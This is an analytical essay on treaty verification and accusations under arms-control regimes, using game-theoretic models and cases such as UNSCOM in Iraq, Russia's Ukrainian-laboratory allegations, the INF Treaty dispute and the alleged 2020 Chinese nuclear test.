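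No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though an accuser needs the support of only about a quarter of the Executive Council. Opponents of red-light rules, which let an inspection proceed unless the Council votes to stop it, worry that they invite harassment, but the Council has never received an abusive request. Its screening rules are therefore untested, and it is unclear whether they have discouraged abuse or something else has discouraged all requests.

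According to OPCW (2025), the OPCW's secretariat is not allowed to start any investigation on its own initiative, so suspicions that no government formally raises go uninvestigated.

### Why nobody has asked

Deterrence, the most optimistic explanation, can account for at most part of the record. The threat of a surprise visit may have kept some members from cheating, and successful deterrence would leave no trace. But governments have also openly accused others of cheating without requesting an inspection, as the United States did with Iran in the convention's early years.

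Syria is stronger evidence against deterrence, because there were violations to find. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and repeated investigations by the United Nations and a special OPCW team concluded that its forces had used sarin and chlorine, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. In May 2026, after a change of government, inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Yet even after a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma in 2018, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory".

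Fear of retaliation does not fully explain why none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members has requested a challenge inspection. A state with many military laboratories or a large chemical industry might worry about being inspected in return, and this may have influenced Washington. But members with little to hide have not requested one either. Nor has Ukraine requested an inspection of Russia, although Russia was already attacking it and accusing it of using chemical weapons, so Ukraine had little further retaliation to fear.

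Protecting intelligence sources is a better explanation in some cases. The accused receives the request at least 12 hours before inspectors arrive, so it learns which site has drawn attention and may work out how. But the convention asks only for "appropriate" information, so the accuser has some room to leave out sensitive details. Governments have also been willing to publicise their agencies' conclusions. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russia was escalating its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine, according to Rampling's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, made on Britain's behalf.

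### Softer ways to ask

There is much more direct evidence that states prefer gentler procedures. The OPCW reports that members have responded to suspected violations by requesting other missions, and lists Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the places its teams have worked. In these cases a government could invite inspectors to examine victims or samples on its own territory, without having to force its way into the accused state. It could also rely on the laboratory results instead of making the accusation itself.

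These missions also commit the accuser to less. An investigation under Article IX establishes whether a member state used a chemical weapon, while one under Article X, which covers help for states under threat, doesn't have to identify who was responsible (International Peace Institute, 2017). In Syria, the members assigned one mission to establish whether attacks had happened and a later team to identify the attackers. The Council's 2013 decision on Syria also let inspectors visit any site that a member linked to the weapons programme, unless the director-general thought the visit unwarranted. Governments that suspected Syria therefore had a way to get sites inspected without making a formal challenge.

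Both sides in the war in Ukraine have chosen a softer route than a challenge inspection. Russia asked the OPCW secretariat for technical assistance in July 2025, according to *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Ukraine ran its own investigation, for which the secretariat promised technical expertise. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* welcomed the offer. When Britain accused Russia again in November 2026, it asked members to support an independent OPCW effort to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. It didn't mention a challenge inspection.

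An inspection inside Russia might not have settled much anyway. Ukraine's report concluded that Russia was using riot control agents, such as tear gas, on the battlefield. The convention bans this but lets states keep the same chemicals for policing. An innocent state could therefore have them too, so finding them in a Russian depot would barely have changed the odds of a violation. The useful evidence is at the front. Russia's representative says that drones and constant fire make it extremely hard to collect samples there and document who has handled them, according to News.ru's *Запад предпочел отмолчаться на запрос РФ о химических инцидентах на Украине*.

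Clarification requests are the mildest option. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused has 10 days to answer, and an accuser that finds the answer inadequate can ask the Council to have experts examine the available information. The test-ban treaty allows only 48 hours, because some traces of an explosion fade quickly. In October 2021, 45 states questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Britain said that Russia gave no substantive answer, yet none of the 45 requested a challenge inspection. The availability of milder procedures therefore can't fully explain why states don't request challenge inspections.

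### The risk of finding nothing

Fear that an inspection would find nothing fits the remaining cases best, especially accusations about hidden stocks or laboratories, where no victim state can invite inspectors to its own territory. The convention's annex on verification allows up to 108 hours between when inspectors arrive in the country and when they get access to the site. With the 12 hours' notice, the accused may have five days to clean up. If the delay cut the inspectors' chance of finding a real violation from 70% to 30%, an honest tip in the running example would lead them to a violation only 19% of the time. A public accusation that nobody tests avoids the risk of an empty search like that of the *Yinhe*, which China was still citing against American intelligence years later.

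The Syrian munitions also support this explanation, because inspectors found them with the help of the new authorities. A team that the old government was trying to mislead might have found nothing, and Syria could then have presented the result as proof of its innocence.

This evidence is indirect, since governments rarely explain in public why they didn't request an inspection. Long disuse probably adds to the problem, because a first challenge after 29 years would be an extraordinary accusation, and failing to prove it would be more embarrassing than if such inspections were routine. The practical arrangements are also incomplete. As of May 2025, 51 members had not told OPCW where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspection teams could use. OPCW warns that gaps like these could seriously delay a response, which would give a violator more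 time.

Failing to use the inspection rules also deprives other governments of a useful signal. Suppose that governments without grounds for an accusation bluff 19% of the time, as in the earlier example of tips, so that an accusation raises the probability of a violation to 0.29. If accusers with real grounds requested an inspection half the time and bluffers never did, an accusation with a request would raise the probability to 0.64, and one without a request would raise it only to 0.19. When nobody requests inspections, the lack of a request doesn't help distinguish honest accusers from bluffers, and the probability stays at 0.29 for both.

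## How are accusations used to harass, spy or discredit?

The motivated accuser in the earlier examples gains a fixed number of points from any inspection, whether or not its rival is guilty. Those points can come from disrupting the rival's work, learning its secrets or damaging its standing. A safeguard against one of these may not prevent the others.

### Gains that don't depend on guilt

An inspection interrupts work at the site and ties up officials. Let $h$ be what this harassment is worth to the accuser. Inspectors may also see things that have nothing to do with the treaty, and whatever reaches the accuser is worth $s$. The accusation itself can damage the reputation of the rival, or of the treaty, which is worth $d$. If an inspection takes place with probability $v$, an accuser without grounds gains

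$$v(h+s)+d.$$

This sum doesn't include the probability that the accused is guilty. If governments ignore the accuser, $v$ falls to zero, which removes the first two gains but not $d$, because the accuser may be speaking to its own citizens or to countries that have no vote.

Suppose $h$ is 15 points, $s$ is 40 and $d$ is 10. A rule that hides nine-tenths of the secrets reduces the gain from a guaranteed visit from 55 points to 19, and lowers the bond needed to deter a groundless request from about 59 points to about 20. But the accuser can still gain the 10 points by accusing its rival in public without requesting an inspection.

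| What the accuser wants | When it gains | Safeguards | How a guilty state can exploit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| To disrupt the rival's work | While inspectors are on site | Time limits, small teams | Stall until time runs out |
| To learn secrets | When inspectors get in or report back | Neutral inspectors, shielding, brief reports | Hide the violation among the shielded items |
| To damage the rival or the treaty | When it speaks, and again if the rival refuses entry | Evidence requirements, a neutral finding | Escape inspection when the evidence is thin |

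### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states agree so few limits on weapons when arming is so expensive. In their model, one state could arm in secret, and its rival could respond by attacking or by arming too. They can instead agree that the first state won't arm and will get a better share of whatever they are disputing. Inspections then have to catch cheating often enough to make it unprofitable, without revealing so much about the inspected state's defences that the rival would rather attack than keep the agreement.

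The first condition is

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S\;\ge\;-k+\delta\lambda M.$$

Here $\tau$ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm, $\lambda$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period, and $k$ is the cost of the attempt. $S$ is what the agreement saves the two sides together, $M$ is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if its rival caught and punished it, and $\delta$ is the weight on the next period. The left side is the reward a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

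Suppose the dispute is worth 100 points in total, 10 in each period, with $\delta=0.9$. War would leave the monitoring state with 50 points and the monitored state with 30. If the monitored state tries to arm, the attempt reduces its payoff by 8 points and succeeds half the time. Success would raise its payoff from war to 80. Then $S$ is 20 and $M$ is 50, so monitoring has to detect at least 61% of attempts.

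Each point of military advantage that inspections transfer to the monitoring state raises the detection rate an agreement needs by five percentage points. Above about 3.9 points of advantage, no agreement is possible, because one state could attack using what the inspectors had learned, the other could shut them out and arm, and their combined gains from breaking the agreement would exceed the total it could divide between them. Distant cameras that detect half of all attempted violations and reveal nothing else are too weak. Visits to any place at any time might detect 95%, but would be too dangerous if they transferred 6 points of advantage. Visits to a few sites that detected 75% and transferred 1 point would work.

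In the model, countries fail to reach agreements because inspectors would learn more than whether each side is complying. If inspections revealed only that, some level of monitoring would always be enough for an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

Governments that intend to cheat can also complain about spying, so their public statements prove little. Coe and Vaynman's best evidence comes from private documents. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty told the cabinet that inspectors might discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had dwindled, which was a weakness rather than a violation. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal.

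### What a refusal proves

Suppose a guilty state would refuse inspectors 90% of the time. If an innocent state would refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal multiplies the odds of a violation by 18 and raises the probability of a violation after an honest accusation from 0.64 to 0.97. But if the site also holds military secrets and an innocent state would refuse 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.73, just short of the 0.75 that governments in the running example require for sanctions.

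Reading too much into a refusal does the most harm when the accuser had no grounds. A groundless accusation leaves the probability of a violation at 0.10, and a refusal to open a site that holds secrets should raise it to 0.14. Governments that treated the refusal as if the site held no secrets would put it at 0.67. An accuser that wants to discredit its rival can therefore demand entry to the building that the rival is least able to open. Before drawing conclusions, other governments should ask what else the building contains and what terms of access the accused turned down.

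According to Coe and Vaynman, almost all the inspection visits that Iraq obstructed involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was helping his domestic opponents at the time, and in captured recordings Iraqi officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

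The United States had reason to interpret Iraq's later refusals as signs of violations. Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, so its refusals at that time did accompany real violations. An older explanation of the later refusals is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, but Coe and Vaynman say the evidence contradicts it.

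### Spying through the inspections in Iraq

Saddam had reason to fear the inspectors. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 to disarm Iraq, depended on equipment and staff lent by governments. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had benefited from its work. Clinton administration officials acknowledged receiving information from the inspectors but described it as a byproduct of their mission (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). They denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. The operation they admitted used commercial scanners to intercept Iraqi radio messages directing the hiding of weapons material, and UNSCOM's leaders knew about it.

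That March, Gellman (1999) reported a second operation that UNSCOM's leaders hadn't authorised. The commission monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites remotely, and from March 1996 it radioed camera images to Baghdad through relay stations. According to American government employees and documents, the technicians who installed the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them. The antennas intercepted ordinary messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which were useful to American military planners but not to inspectors.

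The US government neither confirmed nor denied this. In January a senior official had told reporters that everyone Washington placed on UNSCOM worked for UNSCOM. In March, spokesmen declined to repeat any categorical denial, which makes the report more believable but doesn't prove it. Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the report because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, went further, claiming that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have orchestrated the attempt. CBS News noted that he reportedly didn't offer proof for all his claims.

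Iraq had long said that the inspections were a cover for espionage, and in February 1999 a State Department spokesman dismissed such charges as propaganda for Saddam. Iraq would have made the accusation whether or not it was true, so the accusation alone was weak evidence. Gellman's sources suggested that it was true, and that the Americans were also right that Iraq was obstructing disarmament.

Arms Control Today judged that the reports of spying might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. Iraq had already barred inspectors after American and British air strikes in December 1998, so the reports didn't end the inspections by themselves, but they made them harder to restart. American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international inspections and thought discovery unlikely. The United States kept all the intelligence, while every state that relied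 on inspections would share any loss of trust. These incentives make a promise not to spy hard to believe.

### The complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

Harassment and espionage both need inspectors on the ground, but discrediting a rival does not. Russia's 2022 allegation that the United States was running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories never led to an inspection, but Russia kept raising it in international bodies for most of the year.

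The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so Russia began with questions. It sent them to Washington in June, rejected the answers and asked for a formal meeting of the members, which took place in Geneva that September. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, lists the four things on which Russia relied:

- an American patent that Russia said could have uses in biological warfare
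- collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories that Russia said had little to do with local diseases
- a Turkish drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol
- American defence funding for the laboratories

Each of these would be about as likely if the laboratories were innocent. A patent doesn't show what a laboratory in Ukraine did, and a sprayer doesn't show that anyone had a weapon to put in it. The funding was never secret. Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* notes that the State Department publicly described the programme in 2020, saying it would secure dangerous pathogens and help Ukraine detect outbreaks. Old collections of dangerous microbes are therefore to be expected in such a programme.

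The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022) reached no consensus. Of the 65 states that took a position, only Russia alleged a violation. Eight others said that Russia had raised questions worth answering, 42 rejected the allegations, and 12 supported the consultation procedure without taking sides. The other two were the accused states, the United States and Ukraine. Another 25 states attended but expressed no public view.

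Russia then complained to the UN Security Council and proposed an investigation by a commission of all 15 Council members, which would have included both the accuser and one of the accused. The proposal needed nine votes, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). On 2 November only China joined Russia in voting for it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022).

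Washington's vote is little evidence either way, since the US would probably have voted the same way if it were guilty. The abstaining governments had less at stake, and several explained their votes in detail. Norway reviewed the documents and found mostly Russia's own assertions and interpretations. Mexico said that Russia hadn't supplied the evidence the convention requires, and that 28 days was too short for an investigation. Ghana wanted a compelling initial case before any investigation. China replied that Russia's questions deserved answers and that an investigation could provide them. Russia implied that some members feared angering Washington. That fear might explain a silent abstention, but not a detailed criticism of the evidence.

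The accusation remained useful after the vote. In June 2026 the outgoing US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. The Kyiv Independent reported that they revealed little new and that Russian bot networks quickly spread them. An admission against interest is usually persuasive, but this one confirmed only the funding, which nobody disputed, and Gabbard had made similar claims before taking office.

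We can only infer Russia's motive, but the timing of its accusation and the quality of its evidence fit an attempt to justify the invasion better than a search for weapons. The lack of an inspectorate also helped Russia, since no neutral body could visit the laboratories and clear them. India and Brazil used the vote to call for a binding verification system.

### Letting inspectors in without showing them everything

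Under *managed access*, the accused can protect unrelated secrets if it tries to show its compliance in some other way. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out how this works in a challenge inspection. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals or their traces are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose only some of the buildings to inspect.

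Other rules limit what the accuser learns. Its nationals can't join the inspection team. Inspectors may document only facts related to the suspected violation, and the detailed evidence stays with the secretariat. The host sees a draft of the final report and can ask that it omit unrelated secrets. But the accuser still receives the preliminary report, and if the host accepts its observer, the team must keep the observer informed. Even a yes-or-no finding would tell the accuser how reliable its source was.

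Equipment can sometimes show whether a side is violating a treaty without revealing anything else. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor for a Soviet factory that made both banned and permitted missiles. The sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, changes of this kind helped both sides accept inspections they had earlier thought too dangerous.

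The inspected state also has to trust whoever operates the equipment, and UNSCOM's relay stations show why it might not. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state has complied, but warn that the state may fear that the monitor is biased or that its rival has infiltrated it.

### What the same rules do for a guilty state

A violator can use all of these protections. If a site has 20 buildings and inspectors may enter five, picking at random gives them a 25% chance of entering the one that holds the violation, or 60% if the violation occupies three buildings. A precise tip overcomes this limit because the inspectors choose which buildings to enter. But the convention limits a challenge inspection to 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it, so a violator can stall. It also exempts people and private cars leaving the site from searches, so someone can carry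 out small items.

Shielding can still be worthwhile. Suppose it lowers the chance of finding a real violation from 70% to 50%. If every accuser were honest, inspectors would find 40 violations per 1,000 suspicions instead of 56. After an inspection that found nothing, the probability of a violation would be 47% instead of 35%.

Without shielding, an accuser that wanted secrets would demand visits to all 1,000 sites, and inspectors would stop going, as in the earlier example of bluffing. If shielding removes the accuser's reason to bluff, the accuser makes only the 125 honest accusations and 32% of visits succeed, which is enough to justify the visits. Shielding works only against espionage, because an accuser that wants to disrupt its rival's work gains just as much from a visit when the equipment is covered.

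Evidence requirements involve a similar trade-off. In the earlier table of photographs, only 40 of the 100 real violations produced a strong photograph. A treaty that required one would therefore spare the other 60 violators from inspection, while exposing only 10 innocent states to it. Accepting moderate photographs as well would expose 80 violators to inspection, but also 70 innocent states.

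## What happens when the accused answers with an accusation of its own?

Governments accused of breaking a treaty often reply that the accuser has broken it too, or that it is lying to excuse something it plans to do. Such a reply can help the accused without answering the charge, by making the evidence harder to judge, punishing the accuser, or opening a bargain in which both sides keep quiet.

Blurring works by changing what the audience believes about the accuser's motives. In the running example, if the accused raises the suspected chance that the accuser is acting in bad faith from one in five to one in two, the probability of a violation after an accusation falls from 0.28 to 0.16. That is slightly too low to justify an inspection, even though governments have learned nothing new about the suspect site.

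A state that expects an embarrassing counter-accusation will accuse its rival only if the gain outweighs the embarrassment. A state with secrets of its own may therefore overlook a rival's smaller violations.

Two violators that know about each other's violations can also both gain by saying nothing. A threat to expose the other side is useful only until someone carries it out, so this kind of bargaining usually happens in private. Outsiders should find the violators' silence less reassuring than silence from a rival with nothing to hide.

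### Sources that the accused can punish

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study an authority that relies on reports it can't verify, made by a source the accused can hurt. In their examples, the accused is a corrupt official and the source is a colleague who knows about the corruption. In a treaty, the source might be a company that sells chips to the accused state.

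The inspectorate first commits to how often it will inspect after a report and how often without one. The accused then decides whether to cheat and what to threaten the source with if inspectors come. It can't see the report, only whether inspectors arrive. Finally, the source, which knows whether the accused has cheated, decides whether to report.

If inspectors come only after a report, their arrival proves that the source spoke. The accused can therefore keep the source silent by threatening severe punishment, and no inspectors come. The accused loses nothing by making the threat because it never has to carry it out.

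Inspections without a report give the source cover. They also make threats expensive, because the accused must sometimes punish a source that kept quiet. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of inspection after a report divided by the rate without one. With the payoffs that Chassang and Padró i Miquel use to illustrate the model, the smallest punishment that silences the source is

$$r=\frac{4\lambda-1}{\lambda-1}.$$

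Here the source gains 4 from an inspection that follows its true report, and 1 from an inspection of a violator that it failed to report. The accused gains 5 from cheating, loses 10 from an inspection if it has cheated, and loses 20 for each unit of punishment it inflicts. The table shows the outcomes of different policies.

| Inspections after a report | Inspections without a report | Result |
|---|---|---|
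| 100% | 0% | The accused cheats and the source stays silent |
| 100% | 5.2% | The accused cheats and the source stays silent |
| 50% | 5.2% | The accused complies |
| 100% | 5.4% | The accused complies |
| 50% | 50% | The accused complies, and reports make no difference |

Inspecting after half of the reports works in the third row, while inspecting after all of them fails in the second. At the lower rate, the arrival of inspectors reveals less about who spoke, so silencing the source is harder. But ignoring half of the reports lowers the share of unprompted inspections needed only from 5.4% to 5.2%, so most of the effect comes from the unprompted inspections themselves. The reports are still valuable, because without them the inspectorate would have to visit half of all states.

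The number of reports is a poor measure of how much cheating there is. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, under any single inspection policy, the same number of complaints is compatible with any level of corruption. They cite eBay's feedback system, where 99.1% of feedback in one study was positive, as one that fear of retaliation had made almost useless. Their remedy is to give sources enough cover to complain, then raise the inspection rates with and without a complaint in proportion. If complaints then fall, misconduct has fallen too. This method needs many comparable cases, which an agreement between two states would not provide.

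### Firms, small states and great powers

The model fits a chip supplier, a cloud company or a small state that depends on trade with the accused. An inspectorate could protect such a source by mixing random visits with those prompted by reports and not revealing which are which. This protection isn't available for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the accuser has to request them openly.

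A great power rarely needs cover when it accuses a rival. It often makes its accusations in public, and if only one rival had satellites good enough to see the site, the accused would guess the source anyway. A great power may also gain from an inspection of an innocent state, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel warn that extra cover can help such malicious sources make false reports.

The model also assumes that retaliating hurts the accused itself, but a state loses little by making a counter-accusation. If punishing the source harmed the accused only a tenth as much as in the example, the inspectorate would have to inspect 22% of the states that nobody had reported. A firm threatened with lost contracts is therefore easier to protect than a government threatened with a smear, at least if the smear would do the government real harm.

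### When the culprit is uncertain

Sometimes everyone agrees that a violation occurred but not on who was responsible, as might happen after an attack on the computers that inspectors use to monitor declared data centres. The accused can then answer by naming another suspect.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several possible attackers. The defender can perceive an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or blame the wrong state. It wants to retaliate only against the guilty state. When one possible attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others face less risk of retaliation and attack more as well.

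Suppose the technical evidence is six times as likely if state A carried out the attack as if state B did. If the two were equally likely to attack beforehand, the probability that A did it is 0.86, above the 0.75 that governments in the running example require for sanctions. If B was three times as likely as A to attack beforehand, the probability falls to 0.67 and A avoids sanctions. A counter-accusation can therefore protect A by making B look more aggressive, even if the technical evidence stays the same.

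A state can also plant evidence against another. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers are more likely to imitate states that are aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. An accused state's claim that it was framed is therefore more believable if the state already has a bad reputation, though such a state is also more likely to be guilty.

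Better evidence doesn't always improve deterrence. Suppose a clue makes it 80% likely that A is guilty, so governments act on it. A new test then splits these cases into two equal groups, in which A is 95% and 65% likely to be guilty. Governments now act only in the stronger group, so a guilty A escapes 41% of the time, although they also punish far fewer innocent states. Baliga and colleagues show that a defender does better if it can commit to its response in advance, though this may mean responding less to ambiguous evidence. Such a commitment would also make it harder for a last-minute counter-accusation to sway the response.

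Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, ask when the victim of an attack should name the attacker at all. Blame hurts only attackers that are *vulnerable* to it. Let $v$ be the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, $g$ what the victim gains by blaming a vulnerable attacker, $C$ what it loses by blaming an invulnerable one, and $n$ the cost of saying nothing. A victim unsure which kind it faces should speak if

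$$v>\frac{C-n}{g+C}.$$

The loss $C$ includes any retaliation for the accusation. With $g=10$, $C=10$ and $n=2$, the victim speaks if $v$ is above 0.4. If a threatened counter-accusation raises $C$ to 30, the threshold rises to 0.7, so the threat can silence a victim with good evidence.

Edwards and colleagues use the model to argue that Syria was slow to acknowledge Israel's 2007 attack on its reactor because it could do little to punish Israel. Syria also had reason to avoid drawing attention to the reactor with a louder complaint, which the model leaves out. The model assumes that victims never knowingly blame an innocent state, so it can explain why honest victims keep quiet but not how far to believe a victim that makes an accusation.

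### The missile treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2013 the United States privately told Russia that it suspected a breach. In July 2014 it publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729.

Russia denied this and accused the United States of breaching the treaty. It said that the rockets the United States used as targets in missile-defence tests were banned missiles, that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, and that the Mk 41 launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles.

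The two sets of charges needed different kinds of evidence. Nobody disputed that the targets, drones and launchers in Russia's charges existed, so the argument over them was mostly about what the treaty meant. The American charge depended on how far a missile had flown in tests that outsiders hadn't seen. Even if Russia was right on all three points, that had no bearing on the missile's range. An audience that heard only that each side accused the other could easily have missed this.

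Inspectors couldn't check either charge, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's canister and launcher, and claimed a range of 480 kilometres, but a stationary display can't show how far a missile flies. The Netherlands had already said its own sources confirmed the American charge, and NATO's foreign ministers had declared Russia in violation in December 2018. The separate Dutch check was better evidence than another American statement, although the Netherlands is an American ally.

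The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it fired a ground-launched cruise missile from an Mk 41 launcher. The Pentagon said the launchers in Romania had a different configuration, but the test made Russia's complaint about them look less far-fetched.

In a 2026 speech, the US arms control official Thomas DiNanno said that Donald Trump left the treaty because Russian violations "created an intolerable disadvantage", and that American missiles of the formerly banned ranges were close to deployment (DiNanno (2026), in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*). The United States therefore gained something from leaving, which is a reason to ask for independent evidence of the violations but not to reject the charge.

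### The alleged Chinese nuclear test

DiNanno made a new accusation in the same speech, which he gave to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired. He said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had hidden its tests by *decoupling*, which means setting off the device in a large underground chamber to weaken the shock waves. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He made the accusation while explaining Trump's order the previous autumn to test American weapons "on an equal basis" with others.

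Three days later, China called the charge "outright lies" and accused the United States of inventing excuses to restart its own tests, according to Khaleej Times' *'Outright lies': China denies US allegations of secret nuclear tests* (2026). Unlike Russia's list, China's reply alleged a bad motive, not a matching breach. The motive was plausible because Trump had given his order before the accusation became public. But a government that had detected a Chinese test might have given the same order, so the order is weak evidence about whether China tested.

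The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the monitoring network for the test-ban treaty, responded on the day of the speech. It said the network, which can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the alleged date (Floyd (2026), *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, claimed that this "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China (2026), *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*).

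The network's failure to detect a test did not show that none took place. If the network would miss 95% of small, decoupled tests, detecting nothing would lower the probability of a test only from 0.50 to 0.49.

On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres away, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything but a single explosion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*.

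Floyd then disclosed that the network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, both far below the level at which it can identify a nuclear test. He said the data alone could not establish their cause. The coordinates he gave are roughly 60 kilometres apart, which fits poorly with a single explosion, although locations based on such weak signals may be far off. Ben Dando, a seismologist, noted that only one station had recorded the signal and it could still have been natural (OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026)).

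Both governments claimed more than this evidence supports. How much the tremor adds to the American case depends on how the United States chose the date. Suppose similar tremors occur near the test site on one day in 20. If an agent or an intercepted message had first pointed to 22 June, finding a tremor on that day would multiply the odds of a test by up to 20. If analysts had instead searched a year of records for something suspicious, they would almost certainly have found a tremor whether or not China had tested. DiNanno's speech didn't explain where the date came from, and asking Washington about that would be more useful than asking how confident it is.

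On 25 February, a reporter asked China's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, about the two events. She did not discuss them, but again called the accusation groundless and told Washington to stop looking for a false justification to resume testing (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*).

### When two accusations are more informative than one

A state that answers every accusation with another tells the audience nothing, because it would make the counter-accusation whatever it had seen. Even an honest counter-accusation doesn't change the probability that the state making it is guilty of the original violation, if the two violations are unrelated and the reply reveals nothing new about the original accuser's motives.

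Violations may be related, however, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating may start a secret programme of its own. Suppose both states cheat in 6% of cases, only the accused in 4% and only the accuser in 4%, so each still cheats 10% of the time. After an honest accusation, the probability that the accused is guilty is 0.64. It rises to 0.91 if the accused replies with an equally honest accusation, but only to 0.71 if the accused would make that accusation half the time even when it had no grounds. A believable counter-accusation therefore counts against the state that makes it, and an innocent state might do better to answer the original charge.

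A counter-accusation is also more informative if the state put it on record before anyone accused it, because then it can't be an improvised reply. Russia had made some of its complaints about American target missiles and drones before the 2014 charge, which makes them better evidence of a sincere grievance, though not of an American breach. A counter-accusation is even more useful if it names something inspectors can visit.

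### Inspecting both claims

Suppose an inspectorate investigates both claims, and the original accusation is honest while the reply is a pure reflex. In the running example, the chance of finding a violation is 45% at the first site and 7% at the second, so both inspections would find nothing 51% of the time. The probability of a violation would then be 0.35 at the first site and 0.03 at the second, even though the two inspections had the same result. An inspectorate would therefore need to publish its chance of finding a violation at each site, as well as what it found.

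Linking the visits also gives a guilty state a way to avoid inspection. It can demand entry to a building that the accuser will almost certainly refuse to open, then use the refusal to call off both inspections. If the accuser refused 80% of the time, inspectors following an honest tip would find a violation only 9% of the time instead of 45%. Handling the two accusations separately would prevent this, but governments may accept inspectors only if their rival has to do the same.

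Washington and Moscow did propose linked inspections, but too late to save the INF Treaty. In October 2020 Vladimir Putin suggested mutual checks of the American launchers in Europe and the 9M729 missiles in Kaliningrad. In January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States offered to let Russia confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the bases in Romania and Poland. In return, Russia would give similar access to two missile bases of Washington's choice.

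According to Floyd, nobody can use the test-ban treaty's inspections until nine more states ratify it. The United States and China are both among those nine, so neither has accepted the procedure that could test its claim. The two countries have discussed informal visits to each other's nuclear sites, and a source told CNN that Chinese officials first raised the idea (Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*).

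An inspection now could do little to settle what happened in 2020. The radioactive gases that inspectors look for after an underground explosion decay within weeks or months. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, concludes that the elapsed time and the lack of inspections make the dispute hard to resolve in either side's favour. Inspectors could look for a suitable underground chamber, but finding one would not show that anyone had used it for a nuclear test.

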